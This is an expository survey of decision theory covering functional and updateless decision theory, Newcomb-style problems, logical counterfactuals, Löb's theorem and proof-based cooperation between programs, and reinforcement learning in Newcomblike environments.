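In Newcomb's problem, the FDT node has arrows to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor works out what the same function will return. The two options therefore have the same values as under EDT, and FDT recommends taking one box. But FDT doesn't treat every correlation as something the agent controls. In Evidential Blackmail, the output affects when the agent gets the message but not whether there is a scandal, so FDT recommends refusing to pay.

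*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) applies FDT to a man in Damascus who values his life at $1,000 and would have to spend $1 to reach Aleppo. Death perfectly predicts which city he will choose and waits for him there. If the man follows CDT, deliberates to equilibrium and acts on the resulting probabilities, he stays with a probability of 0.5005 and otherwise spends the dollar and dies in Aleppo. Under FDT, he reasons that Death's prediction would match whichever output his procedure returned. He would die in either city, and fleeing would also lose him $1, so he stays. FDT's advice is stable because his comparison of the two outputs doesn't depend on his credence about which one he will return.

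Their Death on Olympus adds a third option. Climbing Mount Olympus is expensive, but anyone who dies there gets to talk to the gods. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

No matter where Death is, Olympus is worse than either city, so CDT never recommends it. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so FDT and EDT both recommend climbing Olympus, for a payoff of 500. Soares and Levinstein think this counts against every standard version of CDT, though a committed two-boxer can defend choosing a city the same way she defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

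### What each idea adds

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two ideas with mechanised causal graphs. These graphs pair each ordinary variable with a second node for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is its policy in problems with one decision. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor responds to what the rule would produce.

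The theories can then use the same graph in different ways. An EDT agent conditions on its act, which gives it evidence about its rule and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on its act, which gives it no evidence about either. An FDT agent intervenes on its rule, which affects both the act and the prediction.

To ignore an observation as UDT requires, the agent must choose a rule instead of an act, and it must also stop conditioning on what it sees. If it chose a rule but still conditioned on seeing the million, its choice of rule couldn't change whether the million was there, so it would still take both transparent boxes.

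The agent must also decide what an intervention changes. On a physical reading, changing its rule changes only its own machine and whatever that machine affects. On a logical reading, it changes what the agent's code produces everywhere. Combining the two choices gives four theories:

| | Physical interventions | Logical interventions |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose an act after updating** | CDT: both boxes in Newcomb's problem, both if they are transparent, defect against a copy | Updateful FDT: one box, both if they are transparent, cooperate with a copy |
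| **Choose a policy without updating** | Updateless CDT: one box, one if they are transparent, defect against a copy | FDT: one box, one if they are transparent, cooperate with a copy |

Policy selection changes the answer when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, but it doesn't produce cooperation with a copy without the logical reading. In the physical graph, the agent and its copy have a common cause in their source code, but neither one's policy affects the other's, so an agent that uses this graph to choose a policy still defects.

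Either change is enough for one-boxing in the original Newcomb problem. Updateless CDT takes one box even though the prediction was made yesterday, because the graph places the agent's rule before the prediction. Intervening on the rule therefore means supposing that the agent had a different rule all along. A causalist standing in front of the boxes can object that nothing she does now would have given her a different rule yesterday. An agent that uses CDT to rewrite its code at noon accepts that objection, so it still takes both boxes from the predictor that examined it at 9 a.m.

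The evidential version of policy selection gives the same three answers as FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, because the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined. The evidential version also needs less information than FDT. An agent can learn from observation how policies correlate with results, and from randomized trials what assigning people a policy would cause, but nobody has a comparable method for learning what follows from the logical interventions that FDT uses.

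### Knowingly taking the worse option

The most common objection to policy selection is that it recommends acts the agent knows are worse. Schwarz considers this plainly irrational in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see the million and could get another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one. A note from the predictor explains this. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent will never meet a predictor again.

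FDT recommends the left box, assuming the simulated agent saw the same note. An agent that would go left has a 1 in 10^24 chance of finding a bomb there, while one that would go right always pays $100. Going left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb and could save its life for $100, so it isn't choosing a policy for an uncertain future.

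Defenders of FDT accept the recommendation. In *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent refuses to pay a blackmailer $1,000 even when it knows that the blackmailer wrongly predicted it would pay and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. Refusing is still the better policy as long as such errors happen less than 0.1% of the time.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied instead that an agent that refuses would never face the demand if the predictor were perfect, so the case where it does badly is impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant predictors that are very reliable but fallible. Another reply, which a reader quoted to him, was that someone who receives the demand can't assume he is real, since he may be the hypothetical person whose response the predictor is considering. Schwarz said he was sure he was real. If the predictor runs a conscious simulation, the agent does have a reason to doubt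 that he is real, but CDT can already take that into account, as in Neal's argument for one-boxing. If the predictor runs no such simulation, nobody is in the hypothetical person's position to wonder whether he is real.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about how to measure success. Among agents that can already see the million, those that take both boxes get more. If the comparison also includes how often each kind of agent sees the million, those that would take only one box get more. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory. He would compare how well followers of each theory choose across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose. He grants that he can't prove this from premises both sides would accept.

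His Procreation case targets the logical part of FDT. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives here than followers of CDT. This is true if the comparison includes only people who exist, because those who avoid having children are happier. FDT does better only if people who would never have been born count as having done badly.

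### When does a process compute the agent's function?

FDT's recommendations depend on which things the agent treats as computing its function, and problem descriptions often don't specify this. Soares and Levinstein run into this difficulty when they apply FDT to Egan's two cases. In their version of the Murder Lesion, 20% of people have the lesion. Shooting is worth −30 to someone who has it and 10 to someone who doesn't. A lesion can't change what a mathematical function returns for given inputs, so they suppose that it affects which algorithm controls the agent's body, and that this algorithm sometimes overrides FDT. When FDT is in control, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting.

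For the Psychopath Button, they instead suppose that being a psychopath is partly a matter of what a person would do in various circumstances. Setting the output to "press" then makes Paul a psychopath, so FDT recommends refraining. But they acknowledge that one could model psychopathy like the lesion, in which case pressing would be worth 8.9 with Arntzenius's numbers and FDT would recommend it.

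MacAskill argues that this dependence creates implausible jumps. Suppose some physical feature makes people likely to take one box, and also causes money to appear in the opaque box through a process that involves no prediction. FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends taking both boxes. Imagine a series of cases in which the process gradually gets more complicated, until it is a full predictor. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch to recommending one box, and MacAskill finds it hard to believe that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

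Abram Demski replied that every theory based on expected utility has such switches. An agent should prefer an option worth 1 to one worth 0.999, and a small change can reverse that preference. He added that CDT's advice can also switch when a small physical change alters the causal structure.

The reply works well if the agent is uncertain about the dependence. Let c be its credence that the process computes its function with 99% accuracy, and suppose the process is otherwise independent of its output. One-boxing is then better by $979,000 with probability c and worse by $1,000 with probability 1 − c, so the advice switches when c is about 0.1%. At that point the two options are worth the same, so the choice matters little. But if there is a sharp fact about whether the process computes the function, and the agent knows it, then moving from a process that computes it to one that doesn't changes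 the relative value of one-boxing by $980,000 at once. To avoid this, FDT needs dependence to come in degrees, and Soares and Levinstein say nobody yet has a full theory of how similar two algorithms are.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. It could be computing the negative of each answer, or computing the same answers and displaying them in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". The physical process is the same on both interpretations.

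Demski accepted that this is a serious challenge, but thought that people need facts about computation anyway, for example to tell whether an organism suffers, if suffering depends on which computations occur in it. He also pointed out that probabilities in ordinary decision problems are already subjective, and that the dependencies in FDT could be too. Subjective dependencies would make the theory usable, but they would weaken the claim that FDT outperforms its rivals, because if two followers of FDT can reasonably draw different graphs of the same problem, one may take one box while the other takes both.

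### Policies based on early beliefs

Choosing a policy without updating also makes an agent dependent on its earliest beliefs. Suppose an agent starts with a 5% credence that it lives in a world where a powerful being will give it $10,000, provided that it would hand $100 to a stranger in every other world. It then collects overwhelming evidence that it doesn't live in that world. An agent that updates would keep the $100. But UDT still recommends handing it over, because under the agent's initial beliefs that policy costs an average of $95 and gains an average of $500.

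The agent treats a poor starting belief like the fair coin in counterfactual mugging. In both cases, it accepts a loss for the sake of a possibility it now knows didn't happen. UDT has no separate step for deciding that the initial beliefs were foolish. *Understanding Trust* proves that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, but this doesn't help, because the agent judges any modification by the same initial beliefs.

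Mathematical facts cause a similar problem. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may think odd and even equally likely, and choose a policy of paying. An agent that first calculates that the digit is odd knows there was never any chance of the $10,000, and chooses a policy of refusing. The best policy therefore depends on how much the agent thinks before choosing one.

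The designer could let the agent learn and calculate for a while before it chooses a policy. But the longer it waits, the more possibilities it rules out, and the more often it will refuse to pay for a benefit that would come only in one of those possibilities. Choosing early is also hard to do well, because there can be too many policies to compare. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no observations before choosing between two acts could see any of 1,024 sequences of observations. A policy assigns an act to each sequence, so there are 2^1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits.

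### When several policies are equally good

Dai's original rule chose an output for one input at a time, which can give a different result from choosing a whole policy. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. The best output for each copy depends on what the algorithm returns for the other, so evaluating the outputs separately may not lead to different choices. In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent first finds the best complete policy, such as "A if I am copy 1, B if I am copy 2", and then follows it.

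The FDT rule given above also chooses one act for one observation. However, *Functional Decision Theory* mentions in footnotes that its authors prefer a version that chooses a policy, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) describes one such problem. Each of 1,000 identical, deterministic agents can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and the volunteers get nothing. Each agent cares only about its own payoff.

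If the agents all have the same observations, they must all make the same choice. Either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or nobody does and each gets $0, so FDT recommends not volunteering. In the numbered version, each agent also learns its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. CDT and EDT still recommend not volunteering, and loops thinks that the version of FDT that chooses single acts probably does too, because agents with different numbers run the procedure on different inputs.

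An agent that chooses a policy can do much better. Suppose the policy is that only agent 1 volunteers. Before an agent takes its own number into account, this policy gives it a 999 in 1,000 chance of $1 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1, an average of about $999,000. But the 999 policies under which a different agent is the only volunteer are exactly as good, and FDT doesn't specify how to choose among the 1,000. Since these agents are identical, they all choose the same policy, and exactly one volunteers.

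That result depends on how the program breaks ties, which the theory leaves open. Suppose that all the agents follow FDT but each breaks ties in its own arbitrary way, so that each is equally likely to name any of the 1,000 as the volunteer. An agent then volunteers only if it names itself, and there is a 37% chance that nobody volunteers.

| How the agents choose | Average result for each agent |
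|---|---|
| Nobody volunteers | $0 |
| Each breaks the tie in its own arbitrary way | About $631,000 |
| Each volunteers at random, with the best probability (about 0.7%) | About $992,000 |
| All break the tie in the same way | About $999,000 |

A commenter on the post asked whether a good theory has to pick one of several equal options instead of tossing a coin. If the agents can randomize, they can get more than 99% of the best result by tossing suitable coins, without sharing a rule for ties. Agents from different designers would probably be wise to randomize, since they could all follow FDT exactly and still name different volunteers.

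The numbered dilemma also shows how much a policy can require of one agent. The designated volunteer pays even though it knows its number and knows that it will get nothing. Loops points out that an agent that already knew its number wouldn't want to adopt FDT if the tie would be broken against it. Volunteering costs only $1 here, but naming one volunteer would still be better than having none at any cost up to $999 million.

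## Can we define what would follow if a program gave a different output?

To choose in Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent compares what would happen if its decision procedure returned "one box" with what would happen if it returned "both boxes". But the procedure is a deterministic program, so it can return only one of these for a given input. If it returns "one box", the claim that it returns "both boxes" is false in the same way as "7 + 5 = 13". A CDT agent only has to suppose that a physical event went differently, which may be false but isn't a contradiction.

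A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a program returned an output that it doesn't return. UDT needs these claims too, because it ranks outputs by what would happen if its algorithm returned each of them everywhere it runs. *Functional Decision Theory* describes working out how outcomes depend on a program's output, from observation and experiment, as perhaps the largest open problem in studying the theory.

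An agent that is still deliberating doesn't know its own output, so it can suppose each possible output without noticing a contradiction. That makes comparing them feel natural, but it doesn't determine what would follow from an output the program will never return.

### Drawing a graph of logical dependence

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make UDT precise. The first extends Pearl's causal graphs. As in FDT's rule, the agent sets the node for its algorithm's output instead of the node for its act. Given the graph, this calculation is no harder than CDT's.

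Nobody knows how to produce the graph from a detailed physical description of the world. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the graph should have arrows from one algorithm to both players. But the other player's programmers might have written the same algorithm in a different programming language, or disguised it. The agent would then have to recognise the algorithm, and Turing's result about halting implies that no general method can tell whether two programs always return the same outputs.

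Besides finding every exact copy of itself, the agent must account for opponents that only usually act as it does. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. It gets this answer only if the graph makes the opponent's move depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. If the graph leaves out the arrow from the agent's algorithm because the opponent isn't a copy, defecting looks better by one point.

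That opponent refers directly to the agent's algorithm. Others might act on a rough model of the agent, or reason in a similar way because they had similar teachers. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to determine whether these opponents would also have defected if the agent's algorithm had returned "defect".

### Searching for proofs instead

Their second attempt doesn't need a graph. It treats the whole environment as a program, E(), which calculates the outcome and has the agent's program, A(), somewhere inside it. To evaluate a policy, the procedure looks for a proof of what E() returns if A() returns that policy. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. In simplified form:

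```
function UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each policy p:
            if PA proves "if A() = p, then E() = o":
                return p
    return the first policy on the list
```

The procedure doesn't have to locate the agent's copies, because any proof about the outcome has to account for them, whatever programming language they are written in.

Retro Blackmail, in which a researcher uses the agent's original code to predict whether it will pay, shows how this works. Soares and Fallenstein simplify the case by leaving out the agent's chance to rewrite itself. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 (no blackmail), −100 (the agent pays) and −150 (it refuses and the virus strikes). The search goes as follows:

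| Statement tested | Does PA prove it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If A() = Pay, then E() = 0 | No. The researcher foresees payment and releases the virus | Continue |
| If A() = Refuse, then E() = 0 | Yes. The researcher's prediction matches A(), so there is no blackmail | Return Refuse |

The procedure stops before it checks −100 or −150. Unlike CDT's calculation, the proof uses the fact that the prediction and the agent's choice come from the same program.

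No computer could run this search in full, since it would have to establish that some proofs don't exist, but that doesn't matter if we only want to define the best policy. A more serious problem is that the procedure needs a proof of one definite outcome. If the environment is truly random, there may be no such proof, so the procedure would have to calculate expected utility conditional on A() returning a given policy, which brings back EDT's problem with acts that have probability zero. PA may also be too weak to supply the proofs, especially when other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will recommend.

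### The five-and-ten problem

In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if we can prove that a program won't perform an act, we can prove anything about what happens if it does.

The standard illustration is a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The program takes the $5 if PA proves S, and otherwise takes the $10. That looks sensible, since it takes the smaller note only if it has a proof that the larger one is worthless. But the program takes the $5, for the following reason:

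1. Suppose PA proves S. Then the program takes the $5.
2. It therefore gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true".
4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves a statement of that form, it also proves S itself.

So PA proves S, and the program takes the $5 note instead of the $10 note. Every step of the proof is valid, and S is true. The mistake is using a logical "if" to find out how much the program would have received by taking the $10 note.

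Proof-based UDT avoids this error by starting with the best outcome. It first searches for a proof in PA that some choice leads to $10, finds the obvious proof about the larger note, and takes that note. The order matters because a program tests a proof that an act is good when it acts on it, but never tests a proof that an act is bad if the proof leads it to avoid the act.

In 2014, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen turned this into a general result, which Soares and Fallenstein summarise. Suppose PA proved that UDT won't choose a certain policy. PA would then also prove that this policy leads to the best possible outcome. UDT would therefore choose it, unless it had already found another policy with the same outcome. But this would contradict what PA had proved, which is impossible if PA is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradictions. So when UDT evaluates its own options, it picks the best policy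 for which it can prove an outcome.

This protection disappears when UDT evaluates a different program. For example, a program might always return Low in an environment that gives 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA easily proves that this program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves "if the program returns Medium, the outcome is 3". If UDT tests Medium before High, it reports Medium as the program's best policy. This causes no contradiction, because the program returns Low whatever UDT reports.

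One might reply that a program that always returns Low isn't choosing anything. Soares and Fallenstein raise this objection themselves and ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent. Either way, Benson-Tilsen's result depends on the procedure and the agent being the same program, so it isn't a general account of what would have happened if a program had behaved differently.

### A game the better predictor loses

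UDT can also do badly even when all its proofs are about the right things. Soares and Fallenstein discuss Vladimir Slepnev's version of the bargaining game in which two players each write down a whole number of dollars and get paid only if the total is at most $10.

One player is a program that follows UDT and can perfectly simulate the other, a human. The human knows little about UDT except that it is very good at prediction. He reasons that if he writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, so he writes 9. The program tests each outcome from $10 downwards, and the first it can prove is that writing 1 gets it $1. It writes 1, and the human gets $9.

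Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent. But anyone who knew that the other player had written 9, including a follower of CDT, would do best to write 1, so the loss isn't peculiar to UDT. The human's strategy also works only against an opponent who can predict him. Two people who reasoned this way about each other would both write 9 and get nothing.

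Whether the program made a mistake depends on a logical counterfactual, namely whether the human would still have written 9 if UDT answered a 9 with a 5. The proof search treats his number as settled, because the program can calculate it without considering its own answer. But he wrote 9 because of what he had heard about UDT, and people might have described UDT differently if it refused bad offers. The program does well to get $1 if his number is settled, but if it depends on how UDT responds to bad offers, the program might have got $5 by insisting on an even split. The case resembles the predictor who uses a digit of π, where an agent that calculated the digit before choosing its policy lost its reason to pay.

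### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's "Troll Bridge" (2019) describes a case where proof search fails even when it starts with the best outcome. Demski credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay put, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge guarded by a troll. If the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent's axioms are inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, and being blown up is worth −10.

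Suppose the agent reasons in PA, crosses if PA proves that crossing leads to 10, and otherwise stays. Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent, so the agent could cross safely. Yet it stays, because PA proves that crossing leads to −10:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing leads to 10. Since the outcome can't be both, PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
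3. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this too, by following the program step by step. So PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. This reasoning is itself a proof in PA that *if* PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing leads to 10, so the agent stays and gets 0. Adding an axiom that PA is consistent doesn't help if the troll checks the enlarged set of axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency.

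The agent makes much the same mistake as the EDT agent that would take the better route only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Both treat an act as a sign that something has gone wrong with them, so they refuse it even though it would have been fine. But Troll Bridge doesn't require a rare accident, and the agent reaches its conclusion by valid reasoning about its own code.

The only fact the argument uses about how the agent decides is that, unless PA is inconsistent, the agent won't cross if PA proves that crossing is bad. A better search for proofs therefore won't solve the problem. An agent that crosses must sometimes disregard a conditional it has proved about its own action, because the proof doesn't show what crossing would cause. There is no generally accepted rule for when to do this.

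### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes a version of Tennenholtz's program called IsMeBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two such programs get 2 each, and neither programmer could gain by substituting a different program. But this cooperation is fragile, because both programs defect if one programmer adds even a comment that has no effect on what the program does.

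FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, even if the opponent's code differs from its own. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious, because each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them initially got it wrong. If PA proved that both cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. PA can prove this conditional, and Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves that both cooperate. The argument has the same form as the one that made the other program take the $5, but here the self-fulfilling statement leads to a good outcome.

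Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this idea in 2014 for programs with no limit on how long they search. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3. Their PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots.

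Critch extended the result to programs with limited resources by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The extended result covers FairBot and any other program that cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limits, that the opponent will cooperate. Any two such programs cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough and rise fast enough with the length of the opponent's code.

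Searching all proofs up to a given length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. In *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time*, Cousin_it (2026) proposes that each program instead construct the proof it needs and check it. This would take only polynomial time, which grows far more slowly.

The LessWrong user transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), objects that these programs need an arbitrary point at which to stop searching when they are actually run, because they cooperate if they find a certain proof and defect otherwise. The proposed alternative goes through all proofs in order and stops at the first that proves either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect". The first attempt to build such a program behaved like FairBot against cooperators, but it could never meet its condition for defecting unless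 PA was inconsistent. It either cooperated or ran forever, and its designer called it a dead end.

A second attempt, in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (December 2026), does stop in both cases. The program cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent provably cooperates. It defects when it finds a proof that a proof of its opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own. It cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects, but it still cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. The design removes the arbitrary cut-off, but its designer found the two conditions by brute force and offers no rationale for them, so it doesn't yet explain what "I should cooperate" ought to mean.

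These are the strongest results of the proof-based approach, but they don't supply logical counterfactuals. FairBot never evaluates what would happen if it defected. Its designer has already decided that it should cooperate with cooperators, and the theorems show that it can do so safely. A general decision procedure would have to reach that conclusion itself from a description of the game, by comparing the outputs it might return.

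### Kocurek's defence of impossible suppositions

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause couldn't possibly be true. Schwarz has argued that mathematical suppositions are useless for making decisions if they work as they do in proofs by contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars.

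Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks this problem is solvable. He is a causal decision theorist, but he defends FDT on this point. His first argument is that most agents don't need counterpossibles, because "my decision algorithm" can mean two things. The number of planets in the solar system could have been nine, but the number eight couldn't have been nine. In the same way, a particular mathematical function couldn't have had a different output, but the agent could have had a different function as its algorithm. Few people know which function describes how they decide, so when they wonder what would happen if their algorithm gave a different answer, they can suppose that they have a different algorithm.

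According to Kocurek, this reading arguably gives the answers FDT's defenders want in three standard cases: taking one box, smoking if a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and staying in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the prediction depends on which algorithm the agent has, so a different algorithm would have led to a different prediction.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy isn't among his cases, and it is harder. If the agent had a different algorithm, would the copy have had it too? It probably would if somebody made the copy from the agent. But two machines might run the same program because separate teams happened to write it, and then giving one machine a different program would leave the other unchanged. The agent would again conclude that it should defect. *Functional Decision Theory* anticipated this difficulty, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Contaminated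 Worlds Theory*. An FDT agent must imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as though that function behaved differently, rather than just imagine that it runs a different function.

Kocurek also accepts that this reading doesn't help an agent that is certain which function it computes. A program that can read its own source code may have that certainty. FDT's designers developed the theory partly for such programs, so Kocurek gives a second argument for these programs.

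If an agent supposes that a statement and its negation are both true, it seems to have to give each a probability of 1, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the theorist who states the laws of probability uses "not" in the ordinary way, but the agent may mean something else by it while entertaining an impossible supposition. As long as the theorist's "not" keeps its ordinary meaning, the laws of probability hold, even for an agent that supposes what it would call a contradiction.

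He extends this idea to impossible suppositions in general. To work out what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true, the agent looks for other interpretations of the words that make the statement true, then checks what else is true under them. This method doesn't select a single interpretation. Kocurek says that which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and that in this sense the problem "lingers".

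*Contaminated Worlds Theory* uses the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 to show how many interpretations are possible. Perhaps "+" means an operation that differs from addition only for these two numbers, or "1048" refers to a different number, or the two sides use different number bases. Each reading has different consequences for other sums.

The same freedom can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose an agent returns "one box" and its predictor never errs. If "the function returns both boxes" means that every calculation of the function gives that result, the predictor also gets it, and the agent receives $1,000. If it means that the name "FDT" refers to some other function while the predictor still calculates the original one, the predictor puts the million in the box and the agent receives $1,001,000. One-boxing pays $1,000,000, so FDT recommends it only under the first interpretation.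 FDT's defenders clearly intend that one, but no one has specified which interpretation the agent should use in less familiar problems.

### Jessica Taylor's objection

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026), Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong as jessicata, argues that no correct interpretation exists. The title alludes to the fable in which mice agree that the cat should wear a bell but have no way to attach it. Taylor is criticizing the specific rule in *Functional Decision Theory*, not UDT or evidential theories that condition on an algorithm's output.

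Jessicata considers "computational logical counterfactuals", whose "if" clause makes a false claim about whether a given program halts on a given input, or about what it returns. Jessicata assumes a consistent mathematical theory, such as PA, that can prove what a program returns whenever it returns something. Adding a false claim about a halting program's output to such a theory produces a contradiction, so ordinary deduction can't separate the true counterfactuals from the false ones.

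*Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that the problem is open, but at one point calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Jessicata argues that the problem is both difficult and philosophical, then goes further and concludes that the question isn't well posed and the counterfactuals don't exist. If so, FDT can't be adequately formalized, because it needs those counterfactuals.

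*Contaminated Worlds Theory* suggests a way around the contradiction, though its author doubts that it will work. Supposing that FDT returns an output it doesn't actually return lets one prove anything, while supposing its actual output doesn't. One could therefore discard every supposition that implies everything, and the one left must be what FDT recommends. But this method only identifies what a program does. It would discard High and Medium for the program that always returns Low, and leave Low without having compared the three.

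*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (2026), a parable also by transhumanist_atom_understander, suggests why planning usually works without an answer to jessicata. A customer sues a delivery robot that promised the shortest route but took an hour, and presents a simulation in which another route takes 15 minutes. The robot replies that the simulation leaves out the robot itself, and that a complete one would include its programming and so could never show it taking the other route. The judge accepts the simpler simulation, which treats the launch velocity as an input that anyone can vary. Robots that try to plan with the complete simulation only simulate a robot starting its own simulation, and so on until the memory runs out.

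The customer can leave the robot out because nothing else in the asteroid belt depends on how the robot decides. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on how the agent decides, so someone has to specify whether the prediction changes when the act does. The robot's planning software has no setting for this.

Kocurek's and jessicata's views are largely compatible. Kocurek's account shows that an agent can reason coherently about an impossible supposition once it has an interpretation, which answers Schwarz's charge that anything would follow. It doesn't show that mathematics favours one interpretation over the others, the claim jessicata denies. A designer could still choose an interpretation and build an agent that uses it, but would have to defend that choice by its results. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which dependencies to assume. An agent trained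 that way would learn which outputs tend to accompany good results, and EDT already uses that information without any logical counterfactuals.

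## Do agents that learn from reward settle on good choices?

An agent that faces the same kind of decision many times can try each act, record the reward, and favour whichever has brought the best rewards. It learns only from acts it has performed, so it never has to suppose a contradiction by working out what would follow from an output it never returns.

Suppose Newcomb's predictor forecasts each act correctly 99% of the time, even when the agent picks at random. Over many rounds, the agent's average reward for each choice approaches the value EDT would calculate, so the agent learns to take one box. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that this kind of learning leads to EDT in general. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) tested standard learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the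 prisoner's dilemma, and found that the algorithms ended up maximizing expected utility.

Learning is harder when the predictor knows the agent's general tendencies but can't foresee each act.

### When rewards depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, so it rates careful driving as better. But once a whole fleet drives carefully, people learn that they can cut these cars off. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

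In their model, rewards can depend on both the agent's act and its policy, which gives the probability of each act in each situation. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, the agent's own probability of taking one box. On average, one-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Overall average |
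|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking one box, so the best policy is to always take one box.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, a common type of reinforcement learning agent. The agent estimates the value of each act and adjusts that estimate towards the rewards it receives for the act. An "epsilon-greedy" agent usually takes the act with the highest estimate, but has a small probability of exploring by taking another. A "softmax" agent might take any act, but is more likely to take those with higher estimates, and a "temperature" setting controls how much it explores. Both usually explore less over time.

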